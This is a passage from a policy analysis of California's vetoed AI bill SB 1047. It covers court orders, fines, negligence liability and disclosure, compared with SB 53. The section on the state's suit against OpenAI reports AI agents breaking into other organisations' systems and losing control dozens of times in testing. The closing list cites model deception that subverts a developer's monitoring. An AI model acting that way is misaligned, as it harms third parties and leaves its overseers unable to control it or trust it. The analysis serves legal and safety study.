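California could have sought court orders before any harm occurred, contrary to the common claim that it could have acted only afterward, although it generally could not have fined developers until then. Section 22606 of the enrolled text let the Attorney General sue over any violation of the bill and listed seven things he could ask a court for, each with its own conditions.

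### What section 22606 allowed

The harm condition applied only to the civil penalty on developers. A developer faced that penalty only if its violation caused death, bodily harm, harm to property or theft, or constituted "an imminent risk or threat to public safety".

The item on court orders reads, in full, "Injunctive or declaratory relief", with no mention of harm or imminence. It has no starting date of its own, so the Attorney General could have sought injunctions from the beginning of 2025, a year before the large fines became available. Declaratory relief, a court's formal ruling on what the law requires of someone, could have settled questions such as whether a company's protocol was specific enough for an outsider to check. The last item on the list is any other relief that the court considers appropriate. A judge might have used it to order a shutdown or the deletion of a model,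 remedies that the July version had named.

Even the fines did not depend on a disaster. Harm that fell short of a critical harm could trigger them, and the bill set no minimum for property damage. If a developer neglected its cybersecurity and an intruder then used its model to do $50,000 of damage to a small company, the developer could have been fined up to the full ceiling. That damage is one ten-thousandth of the bill's $500 million threshold for a critical harm.

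The theft condition may have covered even more cases, because the bill does not specify whose property must be stolen. If poor security let someone copy a developer's model, the theft probably met the condition before anyone used the copy. The bill's definition of an AI safety incident supports this reading, since it refers to the "theft" and "misappropriation" of model weights.

Other people and companies could have been fined even if no harm had occurred. The Attorney General could have sought up to $50,000 from the operator of a computing cluster that failed to check its customers, or from an auditor who recklessly broke the audit rules. A company that punished a whistleblower could have owed a penalty under the Labor Code. The bill therefore spared developers, whose conduct mattered most, the fines it allowed against the firms around them.

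That left one gap, because a developer that ignored its duties but had not yet caused harm owed no penalty under the bill, whether it had skipped its tests, failed to hire an auditor or never written a protocol. The Attorney General's only direct remedy was to ask a court for an order.

### What a judge would have needed

Calvin wrote that existing California law allows injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, meaning harm that money cannot put right. He called this standard high but said it can be met when an injunction is truly necessary. Mass deaths are irreparable, but it would have been hard to prove that a particular company's conduct threatened to cause them.

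A trial can take years, so in an urgent case the state would have wanted a preliminary injunction, which lasts while the case continues. A California judge deciding whether to grant one weighs how likely the claimant is to win at trial and whether refusing the order would do more harm than granting it. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), the California Supreme Court held that when a public body is enforcing legislation that expressly provides for injunctions, and shows it will probably win, the judge should presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. If the defendant shows that the order would do it grave or irreparable harm, the judge then compares the actual harms on both sides.

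Section 22606 expressly provided for injunctions, so Calvin's account may overstate how hard it would have been to get one when a violation was clear. But a company that had to withhold its main product could easily point to serious losses, so the presumption would have helped the state least when it was trying to stop a release.

Much would also have depended on which duty the developer had broken. Whether a company has published a protocol, hired an auditor or reported an incident within 72 hours is a simple factual question, and a judge can order any of these without burdening the company much. But whether a model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm is a scientific dispute, and the state would have had to win it quickly against the people who built the model and knew it best.

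Timing was also a problem, because the bill authorised a suit "for a violation", and a developer would violate the ban on unsafe release only by releasing the model. If anyone could then download it, a suit filed that day would be too late. The Attorney General could have asked the court to prevent a threatened violation, or relied on an earlier one, such as starting training with an inadequate protocol. The Attorney General could also have sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful business practices and lets courts restrain anyone who "proposes to engage" in one.

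He could use these routes only if he knew that a dangerous release was coming, and the bill did not require developers to tell him. He would have had the published protocol, any earlier audit and incident reports, and whatever employees or journalists disclosed. The developer's assessment of the critical harms its model might cause was part of its first statement of compliance, which it could submit up to 30 days after release.

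### What "imminent" might have covered

The bill did not define "imminent", and the word may apply only to "risk" or also to "threat". If it applies only to "risk", any violation that constituted a threat to public safety could have led to a fine, however distant the threat. The instruction to construe the bill liberally supports that reading. But Calvin explained that the amendment was a response to worries about "premature enforcement", and a judge who considered that purpose would probably have required a threat to be imminent too.

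The state would have had its best case for an early fine if a model had been stolen. It would still have had to prove that the developer's security was inadequate, because a company that took reasonable precautions and lost its model to a skilled foreign intelligence service would not have broken the law. If the security was inadequate, the bill's condition about theft probably meant that the state didn't have to show an imminent threat. If that condition didn't apply, the state could have argued that a dangerous model in a thief's hands is an imminent threat because nobody can recall the copy. An injunction could have done little by then except make the company protect its next model.

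A release without tests would have been harder to classify, because the danger depends on what the model can do, which the skipped tests would have shown. If independent researchers found within a week that the model could guide a beginner through making a nerve agent, a judge might well have called the threat imminent. If they found nothing alarming, the developer would have broken the law without owing a fine. A court order could still have helped if the developer ran the model on its own computers, because the developer could suspend access until it had done the tests.

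A missing protocol would rarely have counted as an imminent threat, unless the company was about to release a model it already knew was dangerous. But it would have been the easiest of these violations to correct by injunction. A company that disobeys an injunction is in contempt of court, and a judge can punish contempt even if nobody has been harmed. So a developer could have broken a clear duty without penalty at first, but it would have risked punishment if it continued after a judge ordered it to comply.

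### How large the fines were

The bill capped fines for a first violation at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and fines for later violations at 30%. Salaries, data and the cost of running the finished model for customers did not count.

Under SB 53, by contrast, only the Attorney General can enforce the law, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, including for false or misleading statements, according to McGuireWoods (2025). Amendments had cut that maximum from $10 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. The table shows how long a company with revenue of $20 billion a year, or about $55 million a day, would take to earn each sum.

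| Law and model | First violation | Later violation | Time to earn the higher sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amended bill, $100 million model | $10 million | $30 million | 13 hours |
| Amended bill, $1 billion model | $100 million | $300 million | 5.5 days |
| SB 53, any model | $1 million | $1 million | 26 minutes |

The amended bill's maximum penalty for a first violation was therefore at least ten times as high as SB 53's, and a hundred times as high for a $1 billion model. But SB 53 is stricter about purely procedural failures, because its penalties don't depend on harm. As O'Melveny describes it, a large developer can owe the penalty as soon as it fails to comply, so failing to publish the required safety framework can lead to a penalty of up to $1 million even if nobody has been harmed. Under SB 1047's own penalty clause, a developer without the equivalent safety protocol would have owed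 nothing until that failure led to harm or an imminent threat.

The table shows the maximum penalties for single violations, but a serious failure might have involved several. The bill did not specify how to count linked failures, or whether a "subsequent" violation had to follow an earlier court judgment. If a court had found five violations involving a $1 billion model and treated four of them as subsequent, the maximum penalty would have been $100 million plus four times $300 million, or $1.3 billion. The bill capped the total penalty for related violations by auditors and cluster operators at $10 million but set no such cap for developers.

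Even so, the fines were small compared with the money in the industry. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a report that AI-related companies in California attracted $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. If a three-month delay for extra safety work cost the company in the table a tenth of its revenue over that period, it would lose $500 million. The delay would therefore cost more than a $300 million fine even if the fine were certain, and it would be far from certain.

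An injunction could have cost more. If one model brought in a quarter of the same company's revenue, a court order that took the model off the market for a month would have cost the company about $420 million. The prospect of losing a product would probably have given a large developer more reason to be careful than the fines did, if it thought the state could persuade a judge.

### Who would have read the filings

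The state would have needed evidence to persuade a judge, and without the Frontier Model Division, no specialist office would have gathered and interpreted it. The Attorney General would have received the filings, while the Government Operations Agency and the Board of Frontier Models would have handled the technical work.

The bill allowed the agency's yearly guidance on preventing critical harms to describe developers' duties in more detail, but developers only had to consider that guidance. The agency would not have received any protocols or incident reports, and the bill gave it no power to inspect, fine or sue a company.

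The board's expert members would have brought useful knowledge into state government from January 2026. The Governor would have appointed five of the nine members, subject to Senate confirmation, and legislative leaders would have appointed the other four. The board's only task under the bill was to approve the agency's regulations and guidance. Its experts had no right to see incident reports or unredacted protocols, so the people best able to recognise a dangerous plan might never have read one. The Attorney General could have asked them for advice, but the bill set up no procedure for this.

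The board could also have become an obstacle. No regulation or guidance could have taken effect without its approval, and whoever appointed its members could have removed them at will. A governor unenthusiastic about the bill could have appointed people who disliked regulation, or been slow to appoint anyone. In that case the original computing thresholds would have remained in force, because the bill provided for a delay, but it had no such fallback for the binding audit rules.

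Under the bill, the Attorney General would have received money only after winning a case. Fines would have gone into a special fund for public-rights enforcement, and he could have recovered his legal costs from the losing developer. But someone would have had to read the protocols long before then, and the amendments had removed the fees that would have paid the division's staff.

Events since the veto suggest that the state could have made up part of the loss by hiring experts, which does not require a statute creating a specialist division. After the 2025 legislative session, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53, now employs Michael Chen,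 who co-wrote *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing that law.

SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices and relies on public bodies to verify their claims. *Trust but Verify*, published in November 2026, more than two years after SB 1047 was amended, also concludes that California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI systems and to make sure it learns enough about serious incidents. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, the Attorney General would probably have built up a technical staff eventually, but for the first year or two lawyers would have had to judge most of the filings with whatever outside help they could find.

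### The suit against OpenAI

Bonta has since sued an AI developer without relying on SB 1047. On 16 November 2026 he filed a case against OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over incidents in which its AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, mainly the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its development and testing, and that it let its agents enter other parties' systems without permission. Under public nuisance law, which covers conduct that affects a community or a considerable number of people, the state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value.

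Neither claim arises directly under SB 53. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) had reported in September that, according to the state, the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

The remedies Bonta seeks are similar in kind to those in section 22606. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists most of them in its title; abatement means removing the nuisance. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments. The state also wants OpenAI to return money or property it gained through unfair competition, give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and pay civil penalties of $2,500 per defendant for each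 proven violation.

The suit weakens the argument that California needed SB 1047 to act before a catastrophe, since Bonta sued without waiting for anything on the scale of a critical harm. He did, however, wait for an attack. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on 21 July. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) is dated 30 September, ten weeks later, and he sued almost seven weeks after that. The case is therefore evidence that the state can respond to a warning, but it doesn't show that the state can stop a company before the first serious failure.

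So far, the state has had trouble finding out what happened. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of. According to the complaint, OpenAI responded to the subpoenas with some public material, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

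OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said in the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

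SB 1047 would have helped the Attorney General get some of the documents at issue. He could have demanded OpenAI's unredacted protocol and audit reports, and OpenAI would have had to send him its incident reports without being asked. However, he would have had no comparable right to internal logs, raw test results or answers to his questions, so he would still have needed subpoenas for much of what he now seeks. Because the bill required companies to record tests in detail and keep the records for years, there would at least have been test records to subpoena. A company that withheld its protocol would have broken a clear rule, and a judge could have ruled on that faster than on a dispute over a subpoena's scope. The refusal alone would not normally have led to one of the bill's large fines.

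The bill's specific duties would have made the case simpler. The complaint alleges that OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state has to show that this made the company's public statements misleading, or that its conduct was otherwise unlawful or unfair. SB 1047 would have required a developer to carry out its protocol as written, so failing to follow a policy in it would have been a violation even if nobody had been deceived.

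But the bill did not expressly require developers to monitor models during training, so the Attorney General would have had to argue that reasonable care required it. In August 2026, OpenAI proposed that California add a monitoring requirement to SB 53, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

The bill's largest numerical effect would have been on fines. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the penalties would total $400,000 at $2,500 per violation. Reaching the bill's $100 million ceiling for a first violation involving a $1 billion model would take 40,000 violations. A deception case could reach that number because courts can count the many occasions on which a company misled people. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in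 penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. Unsafe testing that misleads nobody produces far fewer countable violations, but SB 1047 would have allowed a large fine for a single violation that caused harm.

A prosecutor could also have tried to enforce SB 1047 through the Unfair Competition Law, which treats a breach of another statute as an unlawful practice. Section 22606 of SB 1047 stated that it did not limit other laws, so the prosecutor could have argued that a missing protocol or skipped audit was punishable by $2,500 per violation, without proof of harm. The developer would have replied that the legislature had chosen not to penalize harmless violations. Even if the prosecutor had won, the penalties would have been trivial unless the court counted each day or customer as a separate violation.

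Under either law, an official had to convince a judge before stopping a company. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that on 18 November 2026, two days after Bonta sued, California published recommendations for new AI legislation that included ways for the state to respond to emergencies.

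## Whether a duty of reasonable care adds to existing liability law

When the legislature passed SB 1047, people harmed by an AI system could already sue its developer for negligence. The amended bill would have created a statutory duty to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. The effect of this duty on risk depends on what it would have added to existing negligence law, and on whether the threat of damages can make a company guard against a disaster when the damages would be more than it could pay.

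### How a negligence case works

A hypothetical case in van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung's *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) shows what a victim has to prove. A company releases a powerful model without carefully checking how people might misuse it and without effective safeguards. Within months, a criminal uses it to build a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. A business that sued the developer over its ruined computers would have to establish four things:

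1. **Duty:** the developer owed the business reasonable care. American law imposes this duty by default on anyone whose activities foreseeably endanger other people or their property.
2. **Breach:** the developer took less care than a reasonable developer would have taken, for example by skipping tests for misuse.
3. **Causation:** the carelessness made the difference, because the criminal could not have built the worm with a properly safeguarded model, and the harm was foreseeable.
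4. **Damage:** the business suffered a kind of loss that the law compensates.

The criminal's involvement makes this case harder to win. If the developer could not have foreseen the misuse, a court would probably treat the criminal's act as breaking the causal link between the developer and the harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues thought that AI companies' own warnings about misuse would make it easier to argue that the misuse was foreseeable. But some courts have shielded gun manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable misuse, and courts might do the same for AI developers.

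### From reasonable assurance to reasonable care

Reasonable care is a standard for conduct, so a court asks what a careful developer would have done. The July version of the bill required reasonable assurance, a standard for the result, under which the developer needed good grounds for believing that its model posed no unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Suppose a developer runs every test that experts recommend, and the results don't settle whether the model could guide a beginner through making a pathogen. The developer has arguably taken reasonable care in its testing, because no better test exists, but it cannot offer much assurance that the model is safe. The July version of the bill would have required it to add safeguards until it could offer that assurance, or to withhold the model, while the amended bill would have given it a better argument for release.

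That argument could still have failed. The amended bill separately banned any release that carried an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with no exception for developers that had tested carefully. Ordinary negligence law might lead to the same result. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argues that a company can be negligent just by releasing something that no precaution can make acceptably safe. He cites a 2014 Pennsylvania decision that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows or should know is too harmful for anyone to use.

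The July standard of "reasonable assurance" may also have been hard to enforce. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours stricter liability, wrote in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (2024) that it would be extremely difficult to prove that a safety plan failed to provide reasonable assurance if nobody had yet thought of a better plan. He was commenting on a spring draft that already used the phrase.

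The change of standard would therefore have mattered mainly for models whose danger was uncertain. Such models exist. Ramakrishnan notes that OpenAI reported in February 2025 that its models were close to giving beginners meaningful help with known biological threats, and in June 2026 that one had reached that point. For models between those two stages, a developer required to show assurance might have added safeguards or delayed a release, where a developer required only to take care would have gone ahead. But the July version would also have needed an official willing to challenge the developer's judgement.

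### The four factors

Section 22606 listed four factors for deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care:

- the quality of its safety and security protocol;
- how faithfully it had implemented and followed the protocol;
- whether the protocol was inferior, comparable or superior, in quality and implementation, to those of developers of comparably powerful models;
- how well and how rigorously it had investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risks of critical harm.

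The California Legislature made all four "relevant but not conclusive", so a developer with an average protocol would not automatically have won. This partly answers Mowshowitz's worry that companies could excuse their recklessness by pointing to one another. Courts have long rejected that excuse as a complete defence. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 case in which a court found that a tugboat without a working radio receiver fell short of the duty of care, although going without one was common practice. The court compared the cost of a radio with the value of the lost cargo. Under California's standard jury instructions, jurors may likewise consider custom, but it is not decisive.

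If a whole industry was lax, its members could still escape liability in practice, because someone has to tell the jury which precaution was missing. Tugboat owners could buy a radio, but a claimant against an AI developer might have to argue for a safeguard that no company had built, and might struggle to find an expert to support the claim. Ramakrishnan points out that many of the leading independent testing organisations were founded by former employees of the large developers and depend on those companies for access to models.

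Comparing developers with one another would have worked better when their practices differed. If one company kept its model weights in a much more secure facility, a rival could hardly claim that this was impossible. Only a handful of companies work at the frontier, so one careful developer could have raised the standard for the rest. But if the most careful developer relaxed its protocol, its rivals would have looked better even if they had improved nothing.

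The second factor gave developers a reason to promise less, because a more ambitious protocol contains more commitments that a company might fail to keep. A court could still have criticised a modest protocol for its poor quality, but it is easier to prove that a company broke a written commitment than that its protocol was not ambitious enough.

The fourth factor addressed a weakness in negligence law. A company that looks for dangers creates records that can later show it knew about them. Because such records can support punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation as punishment, a company may prefer not to look. Van der Merwe and colleagues had suggested that legislatures could require developers to investigate and document risks, or make such work count as evidence of care. The amended bill did both. Developers would still have worried about what their records revealed, but they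 would have violated the bill by keeping none.

### What developers already owed

Ramakrishnan thought the bill mostly clarified existing law. In August 2024 he told Marcus that AI developers probably already had the same duty of reasonable care as everyone else, but that this was not widely known. He therefore argued that negligence law cannot deter people who do not know about it.

Supporters and opponents largely agreed that liability already existed. Computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *In Support of SB 1047* says that victims could presumably sue a careless developer anyway and that the bill made this "extra clear". Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* says that liability applies unless a law removes it, and that no law does so for software. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that existing law already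 holds bad actors accountable and that the bill would have exposed developers to liability for harm from models that others had built on theirs.

The value of the clarification depends on how many developers needed it. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey evidently thought an explanation would be useful, since they wrote RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024) as an introduction for developers, policymakers and others without legal training. The report covers large-scale harm inflicted by models or by people using them, and is meant to help developers understand and reduce their legal exposure.

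Since then, developers have learned much of the same lesson from lawsuits. Ramakrishnan lists about a dozen, many of them over deaths that followed conversations with chatbots. The developers claimed to have taken reasonable precautions. He found no case in which a developer had defended itself by claiming that a model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. By the end of 2025, any large developer would have known that it might have to defend its safety work in court. The bill would therefore have taught developers the most in its first year.

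Ramakrishnan's argument applies best to accidents. When a criminal misuses a model, it is less certain that existing law gives the developer a duty of care to the victims, as the gun cases show. The amended bill would have reduced that uncertainty by expressly requiring developers to take reasonable care to prevent their models from "materially enabling" critical harm. This would have changed the law, at least for suits by the Attorney General.

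### What the statute changed for victims and the state

Section 22606 authorised only the Attorney General to sue, so victims would still have brought their own claims under ordinary negligence law. But they could have used a violation of the statute as evidence, because courts often treat the breach of a safety law as strong or even conclusive proof of negligence if the legislature meant the law to prevent that kind of harm.

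The bill would have helped victims most where it imposed a concrete duty, such as recording tests. Proving that a developer had broken the statutory duty of reasonable care takes much the same evidence as proving ordinary negligence. It is far easier to prove that a developer recorded no tests, although the victim would still have had to show that proper testing would have prevented the harm.

The Attorney General could have sought compensation as well as civil penalties. That could have mattered after an attack that cost each of a million people $200, since few would sue alone. He could also have sought punitive damages, but only under the existing California rule, which requires clear and convincing evidence of oppression, fraud or malice, so a merely careless developer would not have owed them.

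The bill would also have barred a developer from using a contract to waive its liability for a violation, or to shift that liability to a customer in exchange for access to its products. This would have done little for the victims of a pandemic, who would have signed no contract with the developer. It would have mattered more for businesses that build products on a model, because a developer could otherwise make them promise to reimburse it for any damages. The ban would have left the cost with the developer, the company best placed to make the model safer, without stopping it from buying insurance.

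A developer might also try to limit its losses by putting a dangerous model in a subsidiary with few assets. The bill would have required courts to disregard such a structure, as far as the law allowed, if the companies had purposely and unreasonably arranged it to avoid liability and the arrangement would frustrate recovery. California courts can already look past a sham company, but the bill would have given the state a more specific rule.

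California has since made one related change without SB 1047, a 2025 statute (Assembly Bill 316) that prevents defendants from escaping civil liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. SB 53 mentions developers' "due care" in its legislative findings but does not impose a duty like the one in SB 1047.

### Losses too large to pay for

A developer that could not pay for a disaster has too little reason to prevent it, as the earlier example of a $200 million precaution showed. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) and found that such a company also has too little reason to buy liability insurance.

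The table shows how the gap widens as the possible loss grows. It uses a hypothetical company that has $100 billion of assets, expects to lose any lawsuit, and is considering a precaution that would lower the probability of a disaster by 1 in 10,000. The precaution is worth taking if it costs less than that reduction multiplied by the loss, but the company counts only the part of the loss it could pay.

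| Possible loss | Value of the precaution to society | Value to the company | Share of the harm it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $50,000 | $50,000 | 100% |
| $50 billion | $5 million | $5 million | 100% |
| $1 trillion | $100 million | $10 million | 10% |
| $10 trillion | $1 billion | $10 million | 1% |

Once the possible loss exceeds $100 billion, a larger loss gives the company no additional reason to take the precaution. A clearer duty cannot change that, but it can make the company more likely to lose in court. Suppose the amended bill had raised that likelihood from 50% to 70%. For the $50 billion loss, the company would then have been willing to spend $3.5 million on the precaution instead of $2.5 million. For the $10 trillion loss, it would have been willing to spend $7 million instead of $5 million, while the precaution was worth $1 billion to society. The bill's liability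 provisions would therefore have done almost nothing about the worst harms.

Weil favours strict liability instead. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite, for which people are already liable even if they were careful. But strict liability can work worse than negligence when a company cannot pay for the harm, because having taken care would not save it from bankruptcy.

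Ramakrishnan illustrates this with a developer that has $5 billion in assets and might cause $200 billion in damage. The first three columns below use his figures. The other columns add the cost of each safety regime to either the damages the developer can expect to pay or the harm society can expect to suffer. The negligence column assumes a court would accept the advanced regime as reasonable care.

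| Safety regime | Its cost | Remaining risk | Developer's total, strict liability | Developer's total, negligence | Society's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $50 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $200 million | $400 million |

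The developer would choose the basic regime under strict liability, because that saves it the most money, but the advanced regime under negligence. This supports the amended bill's choice of reasonable care. But the comprehensive regime, which is best for society, costs the developer more than it saves under either rule. Even with no precautions, the developer expects to pay only $100 million, so it will not spend $200 million to avoid that. If courts required the comprehensive regime, the developer would be better off financially choosing the basic one and risking bankruptcy.

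Weil proposed two further remedies for this problem. One was to base punitive damages on the risk a company could not insure. Suppose a model breaks into a business and does $10 million of damage, and the incident shows that the model also had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected harm from the larger disaster is $10 billion. Under Weil's approach, a court could award punitive damages close to that sum after the smaller incident, while the developer could still pay. But the US Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will seldom be constitutional, and this award would be about a thousand times the compensation.

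Weil's other remedy was compulsory insurance, with more cover required for models with more dangerous capabilities. With a $20 billion policy, the company with $100 billion could still pay only 1.2% of a $10 trillion loss, up from 1%. The greater benefit might be that insurers could refuse to cover careless developers or charge them more. Van der Merwe and colleagues cautioned that insurers might be unable to cover a risk so large and uncertain, and that people often overstate how closely insurers monitor their customers.

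The bill adopted neither remedy, since its punitive damages clause did not tie awards to uninsurable risk and it did not require developers to buy insurance. Even the American system for nuclear power, which combines insurance with a cap on liability, solves only part of the problem. Kierans and colleagues note that the cap helps victims receive compensation quickly but does not limit the damage an accident could cause.

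Recent research mostly treats liability as insufficient for catastrophic harms. Chen and colleagues found, in an economic model of products that use AI, that liability alone cannot produce fully efficient choices when research could reduce an extreme risk, and that regulation limiting the risk can do better. There is little evidence from practice. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, called the effectiveness of legal and policy measures uncertain and consulted 24 American experts to identify the most promising ones.

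Ramakrishnan has moved in this direction. In a *Wall Street Journal* article published five days before the veto, he argued for building on negligence law because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. By 2026 he thought they were emerging, and he now wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce risks before harm occurs, with independent parties checking their work. The amended bill's protocols, tests and audits were an early form of such requirements, so his later position supports those parts of the bill more than its liability provisions.

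### Slow courts and missing proof

A negligence claim can take years or even decades to reach a final judgment. If a company values money a year from now at 10% less than money today, damages due in seven years count about half as much in its decisions as damages due today, unless the court adds interest. Delay can also make a company more reckless. Ramakrishnan warns that a developer facing a ruinous judgment might gamble on an even riskier project, since only a huge success could save it.

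Most claims settle before any judgment, which leaves other developers without a ruling on what reasonable care requires. A federal judge in Florida refused in 2025 to dismiss a suit against Character.AI over a teenager's suicide, but in January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle it, along with four related cases. A settlement still costs money, and the prospect of years of litigation may make a company more careful. The amended bill's list of four factors would have given companies some guidance before the first judgment, although no court would yet have decided how much weight each factor deserved.

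A claim against even a plainly careless developer could fail for lack of proof of causation. If a company skipped a test, the victim must show that the test would have revealed the danger and that the company would then have changed its plans. Weil considers this a reason to prefer strict liability. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the burden when proof is unusually hard to obtain. For instance, when a company failed to warn of a danger, some courts presume that the victim would have heeded a warning. The amended bill created no such presumption for skipped tests.

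The bill would, however, have improved the evidence available in lawsuits. Detailed test records could have shown what a developer knew, and the duty to make a model's actions traceable could have helped victims identify which model was involved. Without that duty, a developer worried about lawsuits has a reason to release a model for anyone to download, because running it on the company's own servers can leave records of what each user did. The bill would have weakened that incentive only where tracing was reasonably possible, which it may not be once someone else has modified a downloaded copy.

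## Whether published protocols and incident reports change what developers do

The amended bill would have required a developer to publish its safety and security protocol before it began training a model, whereas a negligence suit begins after someone has been harmed. SB 53, California's later transparency law, relies even more on disclosure. Its first year in force is the closest thing to a test of the bill's disclosure rules, although the two measures differ in what companies must disclose.

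### How disclosure could lower risk

Suppose a developer promises in its protocol that outside biologists will test any model that scores above a certain level on a virology exam. It then releases such a model with release notes that don't mention biologists. Anyone who reads both documents can see that the notes don't report the promised test. Rivals that made no such promise have to explain why they can't do what this developer evidently thought possible. The Attorney General can ask a judge to enforce the promise, and if a disaster follows, a victim's lawyer can show a jury that the promised test is missing. A manager who foresees these consequences has a reason to pay for the test.

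*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) cites research suggesting that AI developers often respond to public assessment, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or their relations with regulators.

But disclosure can fail to correct a breach if the wording is vague, a redaction hides the threshold a reader needs, too few skilled readers check the documents, or the company is indifferent to bad publicity. Every step has to succeed, so the failures compound. If, for example, seven in ten promises were specific enough to check, outsiders noticed seven in ten breaches of those, and companies corrected seven in ten of the breaches noticed, disclosure would correct only about a third of all breaches.

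Incident reports help only if other people act on them. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposes that developers disclose safety-critical information to governments and to one another, so that each can choose a technical, organisational or policy response. If a model escapes through a flaw in software that several developers use, the others can fix the flaw before their own models exploit it. That works only if the reporting rule covers the escape, the report arrives soon enough, and whoever receives it understands it and passes it on. Neither the amended bill nor SB 53 requires the state to warn other developers, though SB 53 lets officials send incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies.

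### What a developer has to promise

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", its equivalent of the protocol. The framework must describe the company's own approach to ten topics, including the capability levels it treats as dangerous, its safeguards, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models internally. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that the law sets no particular standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to say whether and how they deal with catastrophic risks.

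The amended bill also let developers write their own protocols, but it required those protocols to satisfy the duty of reasonable care and to be specific enough for an outsider to check.

Under SB 53, a developer that publishes a demanding safety plan and breaks it could owe up to $1 million, while one that publishes a weak plan and follows it complies with the law as long as it does not mislead anyone. Both would have violated the amended SB 1047, though neither would have owed a fine until its violation caused harm or an imminent threat. The Attorney General could have asked a judge to order the developer with the weak plan to write a better one. Anthropic had this kind of developer in mind when it argued in 2024 that disclosure alone was not enough.

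How much this difference matters depends on whether a court could recognise an inadequate plan. A court could easily have spotted a missing item, because the bill listed things every protocol had to contain, such as the conditions for a full shutdown. It would have had far more trouble deciding whether a particular set of biological tests was good enough.

The amended bill also reached companies that SB 53 largely exempts. SB 53 requires a safety framework only from developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A new company could raise $2 billion from investors and train one of the most capable models in the world while it still had almost no revenue. When it released the model, SB 53 would require a short report on matters such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but no safety framework or summary of its risk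 assessments. The amended bill had no revenue test, so this company would have needed a full protocol before it started training. Publicity is also least likely to restrain a newcomer like this, with few customers and little reputation to lose.

SB 53 is stronger in other respects. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and say how far outside evaluators took part. The amended SB 1047 would have required developers to record detailed tests, but the public would not necessarily have seen the results. SB 53 also requires developers to describe and justify their redactions as far as they safely can. SB 1047 would not have required developers to explain redactions to readers, although the Attorney General could have requested the full protocol. SB 53 requires developers to keep the redacted material for five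 years but gives the Attorney General no similar right to request it.

### What a developer has to report

The amended bill defined an AI safety incident by the danger it created, and SB 53 defines most of its "critical safety incidents" by the harm they have already done. It has four categories:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
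- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

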